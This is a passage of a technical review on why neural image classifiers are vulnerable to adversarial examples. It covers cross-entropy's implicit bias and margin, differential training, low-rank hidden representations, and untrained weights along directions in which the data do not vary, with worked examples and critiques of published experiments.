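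*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, identifies the limiting direction for a linear classifier as that of the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, this direction gives the boundary with the largest margin. To allow an offset b, one appends a constant 1 to every input and treats b as one more weight. Gradient descent then favours a small value of ‖w‖² + b², whereas the margin in the original input space depends on ‖w‖ alone. Nar and Sastry complain that later authors overlooked this difference and said that cross-entropy finds the true maximum margin.

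A case with one training point per class shows how large the difference can be. Let (11, 1) be the positive point and (9, 1) the negative one. The best boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 10, at a distance of 1 from both. Cross-entropy training leads to scores in the proportion of 1 to −1:

11w₁ + w₂ + b = 1 and 9w₁ + w₂ + b = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ = 1, and then w₂ + b = −10. The sum of squares is smallest when w₂ and b are equal, so training gives w = (1, −5) and b = −5, and the margin is 1/√26, or 0.196. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving (11, 1) to about (10.96, 1.19). This changes almost only the second coordinate, which is the same for all the training points.

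Theorem 2 is the general form of this calculation. Suppose that all the support vectors have the same component Δ_k along each of several perpendicular directions. The margin is then at most

1 / √(1/γ² + b²ΣΔ_k²),

where γ is the best possible margin and the weights are scaled as in the example. With γ = 1, b = −5 and a single Δ of 1, this again gives 0.196. The fewer dimensions the support vectors occupy, the more terms the sum can contain.

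### What causes the small margin

A small change to the example shows that low-dimensional data and cross-entropy are not enough to produce the small margin. If we append a constant 10 to each input instead of 1, the offset becomes 10β, where β is the weight that training adjusts, and the condition becomes w₂ + 10β = −10. When the sum of squares is smallest, nearly all of the −10 comes from the offset.

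| Training method | w | Offset | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, bias input 1 | (1, −5) | −5 | 0.196 |
| Cross-entropy, bias input 10 | (1, −0.099) | −9.90 | 0.995 |
| Cross-entropy on differences between classes | (1, 0) | −10 | 1 |

The first two rows use the same low-dimensional training points and the same loss. They differ only in how easily gradient descent can change the offset, since a bias input of 10 is equivalent to multiplying the offset's learning rate by 100. The way the classifier represents its offset is therefore a third cause of the small margin. Low-dimensional data make the problem possible because they contain a direction in which a weight can act as an offset.

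Nar and Sastry call a poor margin "unavoidable" when cross-entropy is used on low-dimensional data. They argue that removing the offset would require centring the support vectors, which are unknown until training ends. But using a larger bias input doesn't require knowing the support vectors. It increases the curvature of the loss, so training may need smaller steps.

The theorem also describes the limit as training time goes to infinity. The gradient shrinks as e^(−s), so the scores grow only with the logarithm of the training time, and a real run may stop while the boundary is still some distance from its limiting position.

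### Differential training

Nar and colleagues proposed a remedy that removes the shared offset from the problem. Their method, differential training, applies the loss to differences between points of opposite classes. For a linear classifier it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − yⱼ)))

over all pairs of a point xᵢ from one class and a point yⱼ from the other. In the example there is only one difference, (2, 0), so w can grow only along the first coordinate. One then sets the offset halfway between the classes, which gives the last row of the table. Nar and colleagues prove that the method always converges to the maximum-margin direction when a hyperplane can separate the classes.

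Nar and colleagues applied the same loss to the signals in a neural network's last hidden layer, which they found to be low-dimensional. This did not produce a large margin in the input space. They point out that nothing in this method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers small, so points that are far apart in the last hidden layer may still be close together as images. They then replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which trains the score of each point in one class to exceed that of each point in the other by exactly 1. They partly explain its success by arguing that squared error makes gradient descent more likely to find solutions with a small Lipschitz constant.

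They tested this second version on the horses and planes of CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 94.65 per cent, against 93.65 per cent with cross-entropy. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small perturbations, but for most test images it found no adversarial example for the differentially trained network without a large change. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, gave a similar ranking. Under PGD, the differentially trained network was about as accurate on test images as on training images.

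These results are promising, but the experiment cannot establish the claim in their heading that differential training "removes" adversarial examples. Two attacks failed at certain budgets, but adversarial examples could still exist within those budgets. The network also had to distinguish only two classes. The new loss uses both differences and squared errors, while the baseline uses neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Nar and Sastry later found that squared error alone did not protect unseen images of horses and planes, which suggests that the differences contributed something. However, neither paper compares ordinary squared error with differential training in the same experiment.

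The amount of computation is a further limit, because two classes of 5,000 training images each form 25 million pairs. Nar and colleagues report that a few per cent of the pairs were enough to match the test accuracy of cross-entropy, and that further computation improves the margin.

### Linear independence and what the theorems leave open

Theorem 3 extends the analysis of cross-entropy to a network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the network classifies every training point correctly and that its weights approach fixed proportions as they grow. Scale the weights so that the support vectors have scores of 1 and −1. The Lipschitz constant is then at most

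m√s / √λ′.

Here s is the largest number of support vectors that activate any one unit, and m is the smallest number of units that together respond to every support vector. For each unit, the pairwise dot products of the support vectors that activate it form a matrix, and λ′ is the smallest eigenvalue among all these matrices. It is zero if the support vectors that activate any one unit are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others.

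The points (11, 1) and (9, 1) are linearly independent but nearly parallel. If one unit is active on both, λ′ is about 0.02 and the bound is about 10, which guarantees a margin of 0.1. If a third support vector activated the same unit, λ′ would be zero, because three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent.

With d input dimensions, the richness condition in Theorem 1 (squared error) requires at least d points active on each unit, while the one in Theorem 3 (cross-entropy) allows at most d support vectors per unit. Adding points near the boundary may therefore help to satisfy the first condition but break the second.

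Theorems 1 and 3 give only sufficient conditions, so a network that violates them is not necessarily fragile. For example, Theorem 3 assumes training in continuous time, where doubling the loss only makes the weights follow the same path twice as fast, so training on two copies of every point produces the same network as training on one. Yet each support vector now has an identical copy, so λ′ is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Counting each distinct point once fixes this case, but a boundary in the plane can also have a large margin with three distinct support vectors.

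Theorem 2, by contrast, puts an upper limit on the margin, so it can be used to prove that a classifier is fragile. It applies only to linear classifiers whose offset is treated as an ordinary weight. To apply it to a deep network, Nar and colleagues treat the last layer as a linear classifier of the signals that reach it. But a small margin among those signals leads to an adversarial example only if a small change to the image can move them across the last layer's boundary.

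## Low-dimensional signals in the hidden layers

The richness conditions for two-layer networks concern the training points, which an engineer can choose. In a deeper network, every layer after the first receives signals that training itself has shaped, and Nar and Sastry argue that training confines these signals to a few dimensions. Their proof covers deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step in between:

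f(x) = W_L · … · W₂ · W₁ · x.

Such a network can only compute a linear function, so it makes a poor image classifier. Theorists study it because training it is still complicated, since the right update for each matrix depends on all the others.

### Why the matrices lose rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, so a rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector. Nar and Sastry show in Theorem 4 that if a deep linear network has a single output, weight decay reduces each of its matrices to rank one. The training objective is the loss plus a penalty μ_k‖W_k‖² for each layer, where ‖W_k‖² is the sum of that layer's squared weights. The proof compares neighbouring layers at a point where training has stopped.

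1. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole product W_L…W₁. At a stationary point, the derivative with respect to each W_k is zero, so 2μ_k W_k = −(W_L…W_{k+1})ᵀ G (W_{k−1}…W₁)ᵀ.
2. Multiply this equation on the right by W_kᵀ. Then write the same equation for layer k + 1 and multiply it on the left by W_{k+1}ᵀ. The right-hand sides are now identical, which gives μ_{k+1} W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = μ_k W_k W_kᵀ.
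3. For any matrix A, both AᵀA and AAᵀ have the same rank as A. Neighbouring layers therefore have equal rank. The last matrix is a single row, so its rank is at most one, and the same must be true of all the others.

The proof depends on the training data only through G, and its conclusion holds for any G. This is the strongest support for Nar and Sastry's view that adding data does not restore richness. The same proof shows that in a network with ten outputs, every matrix has a rank of at most ten, because the last matrix has ten rows.

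Nar and Sastry state that the rank is almost surely exactly one, but "at most one" is safer because, with three or more layers, setting all the weights to zero is always a local minimum of the objective. Close to zero, the penalty grows with the square of the weights, while the output is a product of at least three small matrices and is much smaller. Training that starts close enough to zero will therefore end at zero, where the rank is zero and the output is constant.

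Theorem 5 reaches a similar conclusion for cross-entropy without weight decay. It assumes that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes, that training runs in continuous time and that the weights approach fixed proportions as they grow. Each matrix, divided by its norm, then tends to a matrix of rank one. This again follows from a balance between neighbouring layers. The difference W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training, while the weights grow without limit. The difference eventually becomes negligible by comparison, so the layers come to have nearly equal rank.

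A year earlier, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) had proved a stronger version in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, deriving the convergence instead of assuming it. They also bound how far a layer can be from rank one at any moment. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions, and their squares add up to ‖W‖². In each layer, all the squares except the largest add up to at most a constant D, which depends only on the initial weights.

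How soon this matters depends on D. Suppose a network has two 100-by-100 layers and a final row of 100 weights, all starting at random values with variance 1/100, a common scale. The square layers start with ‖W‖² near 100 and the final row near 1, so D is at least about 99. The bound then guarantees that the leading direction accounts for 90 per cent of a layer's ‖W‖² only once ‖W‖² reaches about 1,000. For inputs of length up to 1 and a margin of 0.1, the scores would by then be in the thousands. Scores grow so slowly under cross-entropy that no real run would reach that size. With much smaller initial weights, D is small and the guarantee takes effect early.

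### Measurements and theory for ordinary networks

Nar and colleagues looked for the same effect in a four-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, trained with cross-entropy to separate two classes of CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer outputs 84 numbers per image. After gradient descent with momentum, which adds part of each previous step to the next, the signals from this layer occupied only two of the 84 possible dimensions. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, 20 directions carried almost all the variance. The result was similar with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals during training.

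The 20 directions are far fewer than 84 but far more than the single direction of Theorem 5. The experiment covers one small network and a two-class task, and it does not vary the amount of training data.

Nar and colleagues also prove a result for networks with nonlinear early layers. Suppose the last hidden layer only multiplies the signals h(x) below it by a matrix W, without a ReLU, and W starts at zero. The final weights w then multiply Wh(x) to give the score. The first update makes every column of W a multiple of w. Every later update of w is a combination of the columns of W, so w and those columns stay on the line through the initial w. The signals Wh(x) therefore have rank at most one throughout training, whatever the earlier layers do. Both assumptions are unusual, since engineers normally put a nonlinear step after each hidden layer and start from random weights.

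After a ReLU, a low-rank weight matrix can still produce high-rank signals. A first layer of rank one reduces each image to a single number t, and its hidden units compute max(0, u_j·t + b_j). If the offsets b_j are all zero, the signals lie on two rays, one for positive t and one for negative t, so they span at most two dimensions. This could explain the rank of two that Nar and colleagues measured, though other causes are possible. With different offsets, the signals lie on a bent curve that can span as many dimensions as the layer has units. The next layer may then receive high-dimensional signals even though the first layer has reduced each image to one number.

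Evidence about the weight matrices themselves comes from Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. They study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of training images at a time. In a fully connected layer, each image contributes a gradient of rank one, so a batch of B images adds a matrix of rank at most B. At every step, weight decay also multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2δλ, where δ is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The contributions of old batches fade away, and the number of recent batches limits the rank. Once the size of the matrix has settled, it lies within a relative error ε of a matrix whose rank is at most

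B · log(2/ε) / (2δλ).

Galanti and colleagues call this bound generally loose. They evaluate it for a network with layers 10,000 units wide, a batch size of 6, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For a relative error of 0.3, the bound is about 7,100, which rules out the full rank of 10,000. With a batch size of 128 and λ = 0.0005, the bound would be about 2.4 million, far above 10,000, so it would not restrict the rank.

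Their experiments are more informative. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, and measured the rank of each weight matrix by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Smaller batches, larger learning rates and stronger weight decay all reduced the average rank. Without weight decay, the batch size had hardly any effect. The pattern was similar in several other architectures, including a small vision transformer.

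Galanti and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped and rotated the training images, and this data augmentation did not prevent the loss of rank, which supports Nar and Sastry on this point. But because every run used augmentation, the experiments don't show whether the ranks would have been lower without it. Galanti and colleagues also did not measure robustness, and they found only a marginal effect on ordinary test accuracy.

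Training does not always give a nonlinear network the lowest rank that fits the data. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, analyse a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained on just two points. A first layer of rank one can fit these points with two hidden units whose weight vectors point in opposite directions, so that each unit is active for a different point. But if the angle between the points is between 90 and 180 degrees and the targets are linearly independent, Timor and colleagues prove that whenever training from small initial weights brings the loss to zero, the first layer has rank two instead.

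The ReLU causes this, because once a unit is active for only one training point, its weight vector can move only along that point's direction. The two points do not lie in exactly opposite directions, so the two weight vectors don't either. In 288 runs of a simulation, 79 reached a negligible loss, and none of these came close to rank one. However, Theorem 4's argument would also allow rank two in a linear network with two outputs. The example is too small to show that a wide nonlinear layer keeps many dimensions.

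For deep networks, Timor and colleagues prove results that favour low rank. They use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them, and which equals one for a matrix of rank one. Suppose that some network with k layers fits the data and that ‖W‖ is at most B in each layer. Now take a deeper network with K layers that fits the same data with the smallest possible weights. If it has a single output and the targets are not negative, the average over its layers of 1/√(stable rank) is at least

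(1/B)^(k/K).

With B = 5 and k = 3, this average is at least 0.62 for 10 layers and 0.95 for 100 layers. If every layer had the same stable rank, that rank would be at most 2.6 for 10 layers and 1.1 for 100. The corresponding result for classification gives a stable-rank limit near two instead of one.

These theorems describe the network with the smallest weights, and training may not find it, although weight decay favors smaller weights. They also concern the average rank across layers, so they constrain any particular layer only weakly. The proof constructs a deep network whose first k layers do all the computation and whose remaining layers only pass on a single number. Such a network has a low average rank even if its early layers, where a perturbation enters, have many dimensions.

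Neural collapse is another form of low-dimensional signal. The last hidden layer produces identical signals for all training images of the same class, and the classes are equally far apart. With ten classes, the signals are only ten points and vary in nine dimensions around their mean. According to *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), this arrangement minimizes the training objective in deep ResNets and transformers when the objective includes a penalty, though training could still end somewhere else. Neural collapse also concerns only the training images, so it does not determine what signal the network produces for a perturbed image.

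### Does low rank make a network fragile?

Unused hidden directions are harmless if no perturbation can reach them, as in deep linear networks. When W₁ has rank one, it can be written as uvᵀ, so the first hidden signal u(v·x) lies on the line through u for every input. The network therefore computes a multiple of v·x, and its robustness depends only on the direction of v and on how far the data lie from the boundary.

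Ji and Telgarsky prove that cross-entropy training makes the direction of v converge to the one that gives the largest possible Euclidean margin for a boundary through the origin. The result holds for almost all data sets whose support vectors span the input space, or at least the same space as the training data. So the hidden signals are as far as possible from meeting the richness condition, yet the classifier is as robust in the Euclidean norm as any linear classifier through the origin.

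For example, if the only training points are (2, 1) in the positive class and (−2, 1) in the negative class, a deep linear network tends to v = (1, 0). Its boundary is then the vertical axis, at a distance of 2 from both points. No classifier could have a margin above 2 at both, because the points are 4 apart. If the first hidden layer has 100 units, the signals leave 99 of its 100 dimensions unused, but this doesn't change how far an attacker must move a point to cross the boundary.

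In the earlier example with the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), cross-entropy gave a classifier with no hidden layers a margin of 0.196. By the same result, a deep linear network that receives these points, with the same constant 1 appended, tends to the same boundary. The small margin comes from the inputs and the treatment of the offset, and the collapse of the hidden layers does not reduce it further.

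The guarantee holds only for the Euclidean norm. If v spreads its weight evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean margin of 1 corresponds to a change of only 0.018 in each number, well within the usual maximum-norm budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. This weakness comes from the number of input dimensions, though, and a linear classifier with no hidden layers has it too.

In a nonlinear network, low-dimensional signals could lead to an adversarial example if a small change to the image moved the hidden signal out of the subspace that the training signals occupy, and the later layers responded strongly enough to change the sign of the score. The hidden signal can't leave this subspace in a deep linear network of rank one, but it may in a ReLU network, because a perturbation can activate a unit that was inactive for every training image.

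A small example shows how this can happen. Let a network with two inputs compute

score = max(0, x₁) − 20 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 3) − 1,

and suppose that the training points vary in both input directions but always satisfy x₁ + x₂ < 3. The second hidden unit is then zero for all of them, and the hidden signals lie on a line. The training point (1.5, 1.4) has a score of 0.5. Adding 0.1 to both coordinates activates the second unit and lowers the score to −1.4. If the second unit did not exist, an attacker would have to reduce x₁ by 0.5 to change the prediction.

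In this example, training without weight decay leaves the weight of −20 unchanged, because the second unit doesn't affect the loss. Weight decay shrinks this weight towards zero and removes the adversarial example. It also forces low rank in Theorem 4, so weight decay can both reduce the number of dimensions the signals use and make the unused dimensions harmless.

The example also shows a tension between two parts of Nar and Sastry's argument. If no input can move the hidden signals off their line, extra data cannot restore the missing directions, but an attacker cannot exploit them either. If a perturbed image can move the signals off the line, adding that image to the training set with the right label would supply the missing excitation. Here, adding random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each coordinate of (1.5, 1.4) would activate the second unit in one out of eight copies, and training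 could then correct the weight.

Nar and Sastry's pessimism about data augmentation could still be right for large networks, for either of two reasons. First, random changes may almost never produce the inputs that an attacker can find. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker who may change each number by ε can move a linear signal up to 55 times as far as random changes of ±ε typically do. Second, the early layers continue to change during training, so they might compress the signals from the new images too but leave other perturbations uncompressed. Theorems 4 and 5 establish neither reason, because in deep linear networks the perturbed images collapse onto the same line as the training images.

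### Low rank as a defence

Some researchers have reduced the dimensions of the hidden signals to make networks more robust. In *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018) add a penalty that pulls the signals of a chosen layer towards a low-dimensional subspace. The penalty measures the error when an auxiliary matrix of limited rank is used to reproduce each signal. A second term keeps the signals from shrinking to zero, which would make the error small for the wrong reason. The auxiliary matrix is needed only during training. The penalty is a data-dependent regulariser, because it acts on the signals that the training images produce.

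The networks were trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then attacked with 20-step PGD and with black-box attacks, which do not use the gradients of the network under attack. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly, for two maximum-norm budgets, which limit how much an attack can change any pixel value.

| Network | Attack | 8/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
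| ResNet-50, ordinary | PGD | 31.0 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50, low-rank penalty on one layer | PGD | 78.5 | 76.6 |
| ResNet-50, low-rank penalty on one layer | Black-box | 56.8 | 20.6 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | PGD | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-18, low-rank penalty on two layers | PGD | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-18, low-rank penalty on two layers | Black-box | 62.5 | 25.8 |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. It was 95.4 per cent for both versions of ResNet-50, and 94.6 and 94.5 per cent for the two versions of ResNet-18.

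ResNet-50's robust accuracy of 78.5 per cent is almost certainly too high. Raising the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 20/255 barely reduced accuracy under PGD, and the black-box attack was much more successful than PGD. An attacker who knows the network could use the black-box perturbations too, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 56.8 per cent at 8/255 and 20.6 per cent at 20/255. The penalty probably made the network's gradients less useful to PGD without removing the adversarial examples.

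The ResNet-18 results do not show this pattern and suggest a moderate improvement. But the attack was weak there too, since the ordinary network was still 26.7 per cent accurate at 8/255, whereas the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had zero accuracy at that budget. A stronger attack might reduce or remove the difference between the two versions.

It is also unclear how much of any improvement comes from low rank. In the ordinary networks, the signals just before the final layer already had an effective rank of about 10, and the penalty removed most of the small variation outside those roughly 10 directions. In ResNet-18, adding a second penalty on an earlier layer, which outputs 16,384 numbers, raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 31.3 to 37.6 per cent. For comparison, Sanyal and colleagues tried limiting the stable rank of the weight matrices directly, which raised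 ResNet-50's accuracy under the same attack from 31.0 to 37.6 per cent. None of these experiments supports the idea that fewer hidden dimensions make a network more fragile, but because the attacks were weak, the results are poor evidence for a strong defence.

Certified robustness rests on a proof, so it avoids the problem of weak attacks. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) observe in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* that natural images are often well described by a small number of directions. They use such descriptions to improve the guarantees of randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They report better certified robustness in the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

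For the maximum norm, their guarantee depends on how long a perturbation can be, in the Euclidean norm, after the image is reduced to the chosen directions. Even with only one direction, a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can keep its full length of 1.74 if that direction spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, but at most 0.031 if the direction consists of a single number. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, found that adversarial perturbations concentrate in a few directions, for both adversarially trained and ordinary networks. A low-dimensional representation can therefore protect a network only if it leaves out the directions that an attacker would use.

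## Input directions in which the training data do not vary

A training set can have no variation along some directions of the input space. An attacker can always move an input along such a direction, because there is no earlier layer to restrict the change. This is the clearest case in which a lack of variation in the training data makes a classifier fragile.

Suppose a linear classifier with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on points whose second coordinate is always zero. Each point's contribution to the gradient for w₂ is a multiple of x₂, so the gradient is zero and w₂ keeps its random initial value, however many such points are added. If w₂ starts at 5 and training brings w₁ to 1, the point (1, 0) has a score of 1. The score can change by up to √26 per unit of distance, so the decision boundary is only 1/√26, or about 0.196, away. If w₂ were 0, the distance would be 1.

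Weight decay solves this problem without information about the data. If it shrinks w₂ by 0.1 per cent at every step, 5,000 steps reduce the weight from 5 to 0.034. The distance rises to 0.999 if the loss keeps w₁ near 1, as squared error does for training points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with targets of 1 and −1. Only the penalty changes w₂, whichever loss the engineer chooses. Nar and Sastry observe that weight decay is not equivalent to extra data under cross-entropy, but this does not matter for a weight that the loss does not affect.

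Training with cross-entropy makes an idle weight less important even without a penalty, because w₁ keeps growing while w₂ stays the same. But w₁ grows slowly. With the same two training points and a step size of 0.1, it takes about 300,000 steps to grow from 1 to 10.3, where the distance reaches 0.9. In the squared-error example, weight decay reaches that distance in about 2,300 steps.

A coordinate that never varies can still affect the model's output on the training data. In the earlier example with the points (11, 1) and (9, 1), the second coordinate was always 1, and training used its weight, w₂, as an offset. Weight decay doesn't remove w₂, because it penalises w₂ and b alike. Subtracting the average training point, (10, 1), from both inputs turns them into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so w₂ no longer affects the output for either point.

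### Two-layer networks on a flat subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that weight components left unchanged by training also make two-layer ReLU networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The network has d inputs and m hidden units, and its score is Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x). The training points lie in a linear subspace P, so they do not vary in the ℓ directions perpendicular to it. Gradient descent with cross-entropy trains only the first-layer weights wᵢ, whose coordinates start with variance 1/d, while the output weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m. The theorem requires no further assumptions about the training points, so it holds for any number of them.

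Like w₂ in the two-dimensional example, the part of each wᵢ perpendicular to P stays at its random initial value. These idle parts give the score a slope in the unused directions. If k units are active at a point on P, this slope is very likely to be at least

√(kℓ / (2md)).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If the data are confined to 216 dimensions, for example, and half the units are active, the slope is at least 0.48.

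A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists, because other units may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation from the idle parts themselves. They add the idle parts of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of all units with positive ones. When ℓ is much larger than m, random idle parts are almost perpendicular to one another. Moving along the combined direction then raises the input to every negative unit and lowers the input to every positive unit, so the score falls. To raise the score, an attacker moves the opposite way. The same line therefore works for every point on P, and only the required distance differs. For a point with score N, the perturbation has a length of at most

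8√2 · |N| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction.

These constants are too large to show that a real image classifier is fragile. With a quarter of the units active and opposed, the CIFAR-10 example gives a bound of about 47 for a score of 1, while an image whose 3,072 numbers all equal 1 has a length of 55. The theorem is more informative about how the bound grows with d. Training practically stops once the lowest scores reach roughly (log d)², so for points with those scores the bound grows much more slowly than √d, the length of a typical input. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which allows no more than eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their method, and the result about the slope does not need it.

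Smaller starting weights and weight decay both reduce the slope without using the data. Starting with weights a tenth as large makes the slope ten times smaller. Weight decay shrinks the idle parts by the same factor at every step, so at 0.1 per cent per step the slope in the example is at most 0.0065 after 5,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues prove these reductions for the slope at a point, but in their setting the result extends to distances. A ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so for a given score, making every idle part a hundred times smaller makes the guaranteed distance to the boundary, measured perpendicular to P, a hundred times larger.

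Their experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after projecting the images onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer made the network more robust to attacks perpendicular to the data and to unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on its robustness to attacks within the 32 dimensions. In a five-layer network whose training points lay on a line, both smaller initial weights and weight decay moved the boundary away from the data.

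Nar and Sastry's account fits this case well, since more training points of the same kind would not change the weights along these directions. But their suspicion that no effective data-independent regulariser exists does not hold here, because weight decay removes this weakness without using the data. Weight decay does not guarantee robustness to perturbations within P.

### When the data vary a little

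Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed a related explanation that does not require directions in which the data do not vary at all. They argue that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, and that the boundary can come close by tilting along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Turning a linear classifier's weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees away from the first direction, towards the second, changes the classification of only 0.2 per cent of the points. But if the class means differ only in the first direction, the turn reduces their distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

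Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilting to overfitting. They trained support vector machines to distinguish the digits 3 and 7. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training balances a penalty on the weights against errors on the training points. With the strongest penalty, the weight vector was 4 degrees from the line joining the two class means. With the weakest, it was 83 degrees away, and much smaller changes to an image altered the prediction. An intermediate penalty gave the lowest test error. The weight vector never tilted along directions in which the training data do not vary, because using such a direction cannot help a classifier fit a difficult training point.

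Unlike an idle weight, a weight in a low-variance direction is influenced by the data, but a few noisy points can determine its value. More data would normally reduce this kind of overfitting, so Tanay and Griffin's explanation gives less reason than Nar and Sastry's to doubt that extra data would help.

Weight decay helps in both cases, but for different reasons. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) describes how the size of the weights, ‖w‖, determines how much each training point affects the loss. When ‖w‖ is large, so are the scores, and correctly classified points hardly affect training with cross-entropy. If ‖w‖ is so small that two such points have scores of 0.02 and 0.1, their contributions to the gradient are multiplied by 0.495 and 0.475. Training then pushes all points away from the boundary almost equally, which maximises their average distance from it.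 A strong penalty therefore increases this average distance but lowers training accuracy somewhat.

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with all ten MNIST digits. Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced the test error from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent. The adversarial perturbations also became larger and easier for a person to interpret, although the comparison shows only one example of each digit. They found weight decay less helpful in deeper models on harder data, and they suggest that strong nonlinearity may be a fundamental obstacle.

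Whether weight decay protects against small changes in pixel values also depends on how the pixels are scaled, even though the penalty is computed without the data. If an engineer divides a pixel value by its standard deviation of 0.001 before training, a weight of 1 on the rescaled value is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original pixel, but it is penalized only as a weight of 1. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel of the 3s and 7s in this way, the angle rose to 86 degrees, even with the penalty that gave the best test performance. When they rescaled the directions of variation instead of the pixels, the angle was almost exactly 90 degrees.

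### How far real images fit

Some image collections do not vary at all along certain input directions. Tanay and Griffin found about 145 such directions among the 784 input dimensions of the 3s and 7s. In CIFAR-10, Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions contain 90 per cent of the variance and 216 contain 95 per cent. The remaining 2,856 directions share 5 per cent, so their average variance is about 500 times smaller than that of the first 98. In a linear model with squared error and centred data, gradient descent corrects a weight at a rate proportional to the variance along its direction. Many input weights may therefore barely change during a training run of ordinary length, even if none stays completely fixed.

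Curvature is a bigger problem for the theory, because images seem to lie near curved surfaces, or manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than the flat subspaces that contain them. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods to estimate the local dimension of CIFAR-10 and obtained values between 9 and 32.

When data lie on a curved manifold, the directions that lead off it change from point to point. On a circle in the plane, for example, an attacker can leave the data at any point by moving inwards or outwards. The vertical direction leads off the circle at its top but runs along it at its side. Data on the whole circle therefore vary in both coordinates, so every weight affects the network's output on the data, and weight decay cannot single out the directions that lead off the circle. Melamed and colleagues leave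 open the question of when small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to a curved manifold must exist.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the number of directions leading away from the data is a key source of vulnerability even when the data manifold is not flat. A thin tube around a curved manifold has the full dimension of the input space. A classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and still wrong in much of the tube, and each additional direction off the manifold gives an attacker another way to reach those errors.

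Haldar and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence with cross-entropy loss. Their data form clusters whose informative part has d dimensions within a larger input space. Each cluster also has its own small random shift, which extends into the other directions. The network can use these shifts to classify the training points, so training gives weight to directions outside the informative part. As the number of these directions grows, the bound on the smallest successful off-manifold perturbation approaches zero in the maximum norm and a constant in the Euclidean norm.

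They object that the vulnerability in Melamed and colleagues' theorem comes from large initial weights and unfinished training. In the limit of infinite training, the growing weights make the idle parts negligible. The two-point example above shows why this is correct but may matter little in practice, since training with cross-entropy took hundreds of thousands of steps to reduce the influence of a single idle weight. Their stronger objection comes from simulations with cluster shifts, in which smaller initial weights or weight decay improved robustness only slightly. This would be expected if the weights in question help lower the loss, because a penalty that shrinks them then worsens the fit to the data.

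Two further experiments added input dimensions to real images. Haldar and colleagues put a grey border around MNIST digits and found that this let smaller perturbations fool the network. But the border pixels always had the value 0.5, so the network could use their weights as offsets, as in the example with (11, 1) and (9, 1). A border of zeros would have been a better test of idle weights because it would have prevented this.

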